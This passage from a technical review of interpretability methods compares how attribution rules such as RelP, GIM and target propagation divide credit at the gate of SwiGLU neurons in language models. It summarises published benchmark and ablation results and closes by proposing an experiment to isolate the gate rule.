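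For a source neuron with activation v_s and a target neuron with activation v_t, the edge weight is

edge weight = v_s · ∂v_t/∂v_s

with the gradient taken under the RelP rules. If the source contributes a_s to the target's gate reading and b_s to its linear reading, this is the familiar ½·σ(g)·(u·a_s + g·b_s). It is in units of the target's activation, which says little about the output, so they convert it:

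attribution flow = (edge weight / v_t) · score of the target

The fraction is the source's share of the target, and the flow is the part of the output that passes along the edge. Dividing by v_t also gives the flow the correct sign. A neuron with a negative activation can raise the logit if its output vector points away from the predicted word. A source that made the activation more negative then gets a positive flow.

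Suppose the example neuron has a score of 1.2 logits, and treat its three upstream components as earlier neurons.

| Rule at the target | Flow from 1 | Flow from 2 | Flow from 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 1.20 |
| Gate frozen | 0 | 1.80 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| Linear branch frozen | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Fixed-multiplier gradient | 0.80 | 1.80 | −0.20 | 2.40 |

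If the researcher draws only edges of at least 0.5 in size, the half rule leaves only the edge from node 2. Freezing the gate leaves the edges from nodes 2 and 3, and freezing the linear branch leaves only the edge from node 1. The neuron's score is the same in all three cases, but the explanation of it differs.

### Direct and total effects

A source can also affect its target through neurons in the layers between them. Arora and colleagues compute edges with and without these indirect routes. To exclude the routes, they apply a stop-gradient to the intermediate MLP layers, so the edge measures only the direct effect, which passes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Without the stop-gradient, the edge measures the total effect.

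Suppose a target has an activation of 6. An early neuron supplies 2 of it directly and an intermediate neuron supplies 4, but the early neuron also supplies the intermediate neuron's entire activation. The direct edges are 2 and 4, which sum to 6. The total effects are 6 and 4, which sum to 10 because the 4 that passes through the intermediate neuron counts toward both neurons' totals.

The stop-gradient also limits how the split can affect an edge. A direct edge crosses only one product, the target's own, so forgetting the half rule would double all the edges into that target and leave their proportions unchanged. A total-effect edge from layer 2 to layer 20 includes routes through up to 17 layers in between, each with its own split. With direct edges, the splits still compound across the graph because the target's score depends on every gated layer above it, but this affects the flow only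 through that score and not through the edge weight as well.

Ameisen and colleagues mention that their tracing method would also work with the model's own MLP neurons in place of transcoders. In a gated model, using neurons would bring back the split that transcoder features avoid.

Arora and colleagues tested their edges on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that call for a singular or plural verb.

1. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible edges per example.
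2. They computed the attribution flow along each edge by three methods: RelP with stop-gradients, RelP without them, and a version of integrated gradients that interpolates the model's inputs in 10 steps.
3. They kept the largest edges by absolute size and dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.
4. They set the dropped neurons to their average activations and measured faithfulness, the fraction of the model's preference for the correct verb that survived.

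RelP with stop-gradients did best throughout. It reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, which the paper describes as 10% of the candidates, though it would be 20% of the 500,000 counted earlier. Double counting may explain why the total effects did worse, since early neurons would fill many of the places among the largest edges with credit that already appears later in the graph.

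The experiment is a fairly weak test of individual edge weights. The intervention in step 4 acts on neurons, so an edge matters only when removing it leaves a neuron with no incoming or no outgoing edges. A method could get many weights wrong and still keep the right neurons. The experiment doesn't test the half rule either, because both versions of RelP use it, and integrated gradients also treats attention and normalisation differently.

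### Grouping neurons by what they trace back to

A graph with hundreds of neurons and thousands of edges is too large to read. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically turns such a graph into a short description. It uses the same direct edge weights and adds edges from the input tokens and to the output logits.

ADAG then gives each neuron a profile made of two lists. One list measures how much of the neuron's activation traces back to each input token, and the other measures how much the neuron contributes to each of the most likely next tokens. A clustering algorithm puts neurons with similar profiles into groups called supernodes, and language models write and score a label for each group. Neurons have to match on both lists to be grouped, which separates those that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons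 within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods.

For the Dallas question, the published diagram shows only the 50 strongest edges between groups. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of Austin from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. Switching off a group that suppresses southern capitals raised Austin to 98.4%. Switching off most groups individually had little effect. In a second case, the prompt sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off one group of 13 neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though about a fifth of the answers were then incoherent. These interventions support the grouping of neurons, but the edges between groups remain untested.

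The profiles address what Arora and colleagues call locality bias. Researchers usually label a neuron by the text right where it activates and the words its output vector directly promotes. To see how much this misses, Arora and colleagues traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Effects on the output were also spread across tokens. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

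Distant influences like these arrive through attention heads and often through other neurons, so the half rule compounds in the profiles too. A word that matters only because it opened a gate, which opened another gate several layers later, will have a small entry in the profile and little effect on how ADAG groups and labels the neuron. The profiles also leave out the marker at the start of the text, which received most of the credit in later layers. Arora and colleagues suspect this is related to attention heads that attend to the first token by default. Without the marker, the profile lists relative influences that no longer add up to the neuron's activation.

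## How each split compares with interventions on real models

Interventions can test whether a rule's scores identify the parts of a model that matter, though they can't show how to divide a product between its factors. Researchers rank the parts by score, switch off the top-ranked ones or keep only those, and measure how the prediction changes. Only one published experiment on gated MLPs appears to do this while varying nothing except how the rule weights the two branches. The others also vary the treatment of normalisation, attention or the activation function.

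### A sweep over the branch weights

Jantsch and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied μ_up, the fraction of a gated neuron's credit that goes to the linear branch, from 0 to 1 and kept the method's default split in attention.

Two curves determine the score of a setting.

1. For disruption, they set the top-ranked parts to zero, more and more of them, and tracked the probability of the correct next token as a percentage of its original value. A good ranking makes it fall quickly.
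2. For recovery, they set everything except the top-ranked parts to zero. A good ranking brings the probability back with few parts.

The score is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve. One sweep covered input tokens, using 1,000 short film reviews from IMDb that the model had to classify as positive or negative. Another covered attention heads and MLP neurons, using indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

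| Weight on the linear branch | Tokens, film reviews | Heads and neurons, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear branch frozen) | 32.4 | 144.4 |
| 0.1 | – | 153.4 |
| 0.2 | 38.1 | 148.6 |
| 0.3 | – | 132.5 |
| 0.4 | 38.9 | – |
| 0.5 (half rule) | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 0.6 | 36.9 | – |
| 0.7 | – | 56.8 |
| 0.9 | 29.6 | – |
| 1 (gate frozen) | 26.2 | 45.0 |

Freezing the gate did worst in both columns. This is the clearest result in the sweep, and it is evidence against applying the signal-take-all rule from LSTMs to SwiGLU. The half rule is close to the best setting for tokens but far from it for components, where moving most of the credit to the gate branch raised the score by 75%.

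The choice of weight mattered more than the choice of method. In the paper's main comparison, Layer-wise Target Propagation with equal weights scored 86.9 on the component task, 2.5 points above attribution patching at 84.4. Across the sweep of weights, scores on the same task varied by 108 points.

The peak for tokens is less certain, because scores between weights of 0.2 and 0.6 differ by only two points and the results come from a single run. With equal weights, the method scored 30.2 on film reviews in the main comparison and 38.3 in the sweep, a gap of 8.1 points.

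### Why tokens and components disagree

The two columns differ in both the task and the kind of part ranked (tokens or components), so comparing them can't show which difference changed the best weight. Jantsch and colleagues also tested both kinds of part on a single set of factual statements. Token rankings worked best with 50% to 70% of the credit on the direct paths (attention values and linear branches), and component rankings with about 20%. The kind of part therefore seems to affect the best weight even when the task stays the same.

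They conclude that locating individual components depends on the paths that control information flow (the gates, queries and keys). Their attention results only partly support this, since the strong preference for control was specific to the MLP. When they kept the MLP weights equal and varied attention, the indirect-object score was highest, at 87.7, with half the credit on the values, and fell to 54.1 with none on them.

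This preference would have to come from what the two branches read in this model, or from the test, since the arithmetic of a gated neuron doesn't explain it: a zero in either branch makes the neuron's output zero. A token's credit may be less sensitive to the weights because it adds up over a very large number of paths, so a bias towards one branch is more likely to average out. A neuron in a late layer reaches the output through far fewer gates. Nobody has tested this explanation.

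The weights affect a neuron's score only through the gates of later layers. The component column therefore measures how well each setting ranks heads and neurons by their direct effect on the output and their influence on later gated neurons.

### What zero ablation measures

Although the score is based on percentages, it can exceed 100 because a small set of components can give the correct name a higher probability than the whole model does. On the indirect-object task, Jantsch and colleagues found that keeping about 0.001% of the components raised this probability above 140% of its original value. The probability fell again as they restored components that suppress the correct name.

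A ranking can therefore score higher on this test by finding the components the model relies on or by leaving suppressors until last. A setting that scores 153 may separate helpers from suppressors better without estimating the size of their effects any better.

Setting activations to zero also puts the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Normalisation makes this worse for gated neurons. If zeroing most of the model halves the size of the residual stream, the normalisation divisor halves too, and each remaining contribution to g and u doubles. A neuron with an open gate whose sources all remain then produces roughly four times its normal activation, compared with about twice for an ungated neuron with a large positive input.

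To check for such artefacts, Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with activation patching, which replaces activations with realistic values. They scored all 1,024 attention heads on 200 indirect-object prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a clear causal effect, the two methods always agreed on the sign, and the rank correlation was 0.905. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

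This supports the method with its default settings. It doesn't show whether a linear-branch weight of 0.1 would also agree better with patching, and it covers heads but not MLP neurons.

### Comparison with attribution patching

Jantsch and colleagues also compared their method, with equal weights, against attribution patching on six models. Attribution patching uses ordinary gradients, so the doubling occurs at every gate. Of the six models, only GPT-2 Large has no gated neurons.

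| Model | Facts: attribution patching | Facts: target propagation | Indirect objects: attribution patching | Indirect objects: target propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 120.8 | 136.5 | 76.3 | 127.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4 | 123.5 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 107.7 | 143.8 | 104.5 | 172.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.0 | 104.4 | 32.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.7 | 187.6 | 54.1 | 126.9 |
| GPT-2 Large (ungated) | 230.7 | 191.1 | 142.0 | 112.3 |

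Target propagation does better than the other method on both tasks for every gated model, and worse on both for GPT-2 Large, the only ungated one. Doubling at the gates would produce this pattern. But the two methods also treat attention and normalisation differently, and GPT-2 Large differs from the other models in age, size and training as well as in its MLP layers. With only one ungated model, it isn't possible to tell which of these factors explains the pattern.

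A much simpler baseline that ranks only attention heads, by activation size, scored 92.9 on indirect objects in Llama-3.1-8B and 82.5 in Qwen3-4B, above both methods in the table. So a method can do well on this task without assigning any credit through an MLP.

### Correlations with activation patching

Jafari and colleagues tested how closely RelP reproduces the effects that activation patching measures. They used 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in which the two names swap roles. For each pair, they patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and measured how much the difference between the two names' logits changed. They then correlated these changes with the estimates from attribution patching and from RelP.

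The half rule applies to three of their eight models. The table shows each correlation with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Patched activations | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Attention outputs | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Residual stream | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.23 → 0.55 |

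RelP improves all nine correlations. The result for Qwen2-7B is still weak, and it is the largest model in the study.

The paper's best-known figure is the rise from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. This rise cannot support the half rule, because GPT-2 has no gated product to which the rule could apply. Jafari and colleagues used ordinary gradients for attention in every model, so the whole improvement in GPT-2 comes from freezing the normalisation divisors and the multiplier inside GELU.

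The ungated models show how much these other two changes can raise the correlation. For MLP outputs, the average correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.97 in the five ungated models (GPT-2 and Pythia) and from 0.70 to 0.85 in the three gated models. For the residual stream, the average gain is larger in the gated models (0.31) than in the ungated ones (0.18). Neither comparison isolates the effect of the half rule, since the gated models may have had different problems to begin with.

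Correlation is also insensitive to the overall scale of the estimates. If a rule doubled every estimate, its correlation with activation patching would stay the same. The correlation changes only when a rule alters the relative sizes of estimates, for example by inflating early layers more than late ones. RelP could therefore correlate highly with activation patching while underestimating effects throughout, as the half rule does when two prompts differ only in what reaches one branch.

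The two groups also reached very different conclusions about attribution patching on the same model and task. On indirect objects in GPT-2 Large, one group found that attribution patching's estimates for whole MLP layer outputs were almost uncorrelated with the results of activation patching between prompts. Jantsch and colleagues found that it produced the best ranking of heads and neurons in their tests, which set these small components to zero. The groups studied different units and interventions, so a result for one kind doesn't carry over to another.

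### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used the singular and plural verb task to test how well RelP ranks individual neurons before they used it to test edges. The task has four types of sentences. In one example, "The secretaries near the cars" calls for "have" rather than "has". For each type, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the ranking on 40 other pairs, again setting the discarded neurons to their average activations.

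Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, the fraction of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when they switch off the circuit and leave everything else on. A lower value is better. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect values on both measures. The model has roughly 450,000 neurons at each token position.

Integrated gradients applied to each activation needed more neurons than RelP to reach the same faithfulness. RelP also did better on whole MLP outputs and on the residual stream, but not on sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream.

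In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons using zero as the baseline instead of a comparison sentence. RelP again needed fewer neurons, whether they replaced the discarded activations with averages or with zeros. The half rule conserves credit for only one of the two baselines, but RelP did better with both, so its advantage on this task probably doesn't depend on the credits adding up exactly.

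The comparison between RelP and integrated gradients is weak evidence about the gate rule, because RelP also changes the treatment of normalisation, attention and the SiLU. Integrated gradients changes none of these, and it estimates patching effects instead of shares. Comparing RelP with a version without the halving would have been more informative and would have required one extra backward pass per sentence.

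### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. Its circuit track ranks the connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, keeps between 0.1% and 100% of them, and replaces the activations along the rest with values from a different prompt. MIB summarizes the resulting faithfulness curve with CPR, the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD, the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

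On CMD, Arora and colleagues found no overall advantage for RelP in Llama 3.1.

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
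| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Edge attribution patching uses ordinary gradients, so it freezes nothing and keeps the doubling at every gate. It ties with RelP on average, scoring higher on two tasks and lower on two. The RelP row shows the best of several variants, averaged over three random seeds, which gives RelP a small advantage. The paper's main text still calls RelP the best method on the benchmark.

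The tie may be partly due to counting each MLP layer as a single node, which hides most of the differences between neurons. CMD also ranks connections by the absolute size of their scores, so a method gains nothing from getting the signs right.

### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Edin and colleagues obtained much better results on CPR, which keeps the signs. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways.

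GIM's first change is to recompute the attention softmax at a temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly and stops the gradient from vanishing. The gradient can vanish when two earlier tokens carry the same information. If each has an attention weight of 0.5, lowering the attention score of one shifts the weight to the other, so the output stays the same and the gradient for each score is close to zero, even though lowering both scores would change the output. The second change freezes the normalisation divisors.

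The third change, gradient normalisation, halves the gradient at the two products in attention and the one in the MLP, so it includes the half rule. It doesn't include the fixed-multiplier SiLU, so the total credit at a gated neuron still varies with g.

Averaged over the benchmark's tasks and models, GIM reached a CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients over inputs, 0.93 for edge attribution patching and 0.27 for a random ranking. On the indirect-object task, replacing edge attribution patching with GIM raised CPR from 1.20 to 2.24 in GPT-2, from 0.26 to 2.02 in Qwen2.5, from 1.29 to 3.54 in Gemma 2 and from 0.85 to 2.54 in Llama 3.1. The gains are larger in the three gated models, but there is also a substantial gain in GPT-2, where GIM's third change acts only in attention.

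On CMD, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR comes from separating positive from negative contributions, a distinction CMD doesn't measure. They also object that CMD penalises a method for finding components that work against the answer.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that CPR relies on the difference between two logits, which has no upper limit, so a very high faithfulness at one circuit size can make up for poor results at others. CPR also gives most of its weight to large circuits. A random ranking scores about 0.25 simply because faithfulness rises to 1 as the last half of the model is restored.

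Their own method learns its ranking of components by training. It repeatedly keeps a random number of components, replaces the others with values from another prompt, and adjusts the scores to improve the prediction. It leads the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. It doesn't need a rule for dividing credit at the gate because it optimises the result of the intervention directly. Its ranking disagrees with those of the gradient methods mainly over the MLP layers. This shows that gradient methods could score MLPs better, but it doesn't show which part of the calculation is at fault.

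### Removing one change at a time

Edin and colleagues tested their three changes separately, leaving out one at a time, on six datasets and five gated models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used input tokens instead of circuits because this takes less compute. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls as they remove the highest-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls as they remove the lowest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. The table gives the averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

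| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Leaving out the halving made both measures worse in all 30 combinations. In Gemma 2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 0.59 to 0.09. The softmax change, the paper's main novelty, made little difference on average.

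This is the best evidence that correcting for products matters in gated language models. It doesn't isolate the effect of the MLP gate, because the version without halving drops the correction at all three products together, two in each attention layer and one in each MLP layer. Most of the benefit could come from attention, and the results would look the same if halving at the MLP gate did nothing or did slight harm.

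The test also compares halving to applying no correction, not to other weights that conserve the total, so it doesn't show whether equal weights are better than the gate-heavy ones that did well in the component sweep.

### How normalisation and halving interact

The effects of the changes don't add up, because the normalisation rule determines how much credit there is to halve. Measuring each change separately is therefore not enough.

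If the normalisation divisor is free to vary, doubling the vectors of all upstream components doubles both the residual stream and the divisor, so g, u and the activation stay the same. The activation is therefore homogeneous of degree 0 in the upstream components, and by Euler's theorem their credits sum to zero, apart from a small deviation caused by the tiny constant that models add to the divisor. Freezing the divisor and the SiLU's multiplier raises the degree to 2 and the sum to 2h.

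| Divisor | Sum of credits without halving | Sum of credits with halving |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen | 2h | h |

Halving restores the correct total only if the divisor is frozen. If the divisor is free, the total isn't doubled, but halving still shrinks the individual credits relative to paths that bypass the neuron. Edin and colleagues report that halving and freezing together bring considerably larger gains than either alone, which is consistent with this explanation.

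Conservation measurements on a whole model support the same conclusion. Jantsch and colleagues measured the average gap between the summed credits of the input tokens and the explained logit, as a fraction of that logit. For input-times-gradient the gap was 1.01, which fits a total near zero better than one inflated by doubling at every layer. Their own method had a gap of 0.73, because its approximation of the softmax loses about 2.3% of the credit per layer. So even the weight sweep tested the MLP weights inside a method that loses much of the credit elsewhere.

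Two studies of the half rule could therefore both be correct even if one finds almost no benefit from adding it to ordinary gradients and the other finds a large benefit from adding it to a method with frozen normalisation.

### Recent studies with bundled rules

Later work has continued to choose rules in combination. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies relevance propagation to models of gene activity in cells. For each model, it uses the set of rules whose rankings performed best when the researchers masked genes. That set includes the half rule for a model based on Gemma 2 but not for one based on Pythia, which has no gated neurons. This is a sensible way to choose a method, but it tests only whole sets of rules.

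*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) checks two other choices in a RelP-style analysis of Pythia-1B. With the stop-gradient on other MLP layers removed, all 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35. The second check used integrated gradients. The gate rule doesn't apply to this model either.

The Mamba experiment is still the closest thing to a controlled comparison of named gate rules. In it, the half rule beat both a frozen gate and no correction. However, Mamba's gate multiplies a different kind of signal from the gate in a gated MLP, and the experiment scored inputs. The sweep by Jantsch and colleagues is the only result for SwiGLU, and it favours the half rule on one of its two tasks.

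### An experiment that would isolate the gate rule

A decisive experiment would change only the backward pass through the gated product and compare the scores with measured effects on individual neurons.

1. Choose a gated model and save the normalisation divisors, attention patterns and activations from a set of ordinary prompts.
2. Compute scores for every neuron with the divisors, attention patterns and σ(g) frozen. Repeat this with full credit to both branches, then with gate weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
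3. Draw a random sample of neurons from every layer, including some with low scores, so that the sample also contains components that a rule wrongly ignores.
4. Patch each sampled neuron and rerun the later layers with the saved divisors and attention patterns held in place. Any error in the scores then comes from the gated neurons.
5. Patch the same neurons again and let the whole model recompute, which shows whether the best rule in step 4 is still the best in normal use.

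This would take a modest amount of compute. With 500 neurons and 100 prompts, each round of patching takes 50,000 runs, and the six rules add only 600 backward passes. Using both zero and a second prompt as baselines would double the number of patching runs.

The analysis should compare the sizes of the effects as well as their ranking. One useful measure is the ratio of the measured effect to the score in each layer. If most neurons influence later gated neurons through a single branch, the half rule should underestimate their effects by a factor that grows with the number of gates in between. If most neurons feed both branches in the same direction, the uncorrected gradient should overestimate their effects by a factor that also grows with the number of gates. Sorting the neurons by how evenly they contribute to the two branches downstream could test this.

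Running the comparison on a bilinear model too would separate error caused by the product from error caused by the SiLU. Bilinear layers have no σ(g) to freeze, so any error remaining in step 4 would come from multiplication alone.

A smaller test would settle part of the disagreement in the weight sweep. Jantsch and colleagues measured the patching effects of 1,024 attention heads on the indirect-object task, but compared them only with the scores from equal weights. Rescoring these heads with a linear-branch weight of 0.1 would need one backward pass per prompt and no new patching. If the agreement with patching improved, the preference for the gate branch would reflect how the model works on this task. If it got worse, the score of 153 would more likely result from zero ablation.
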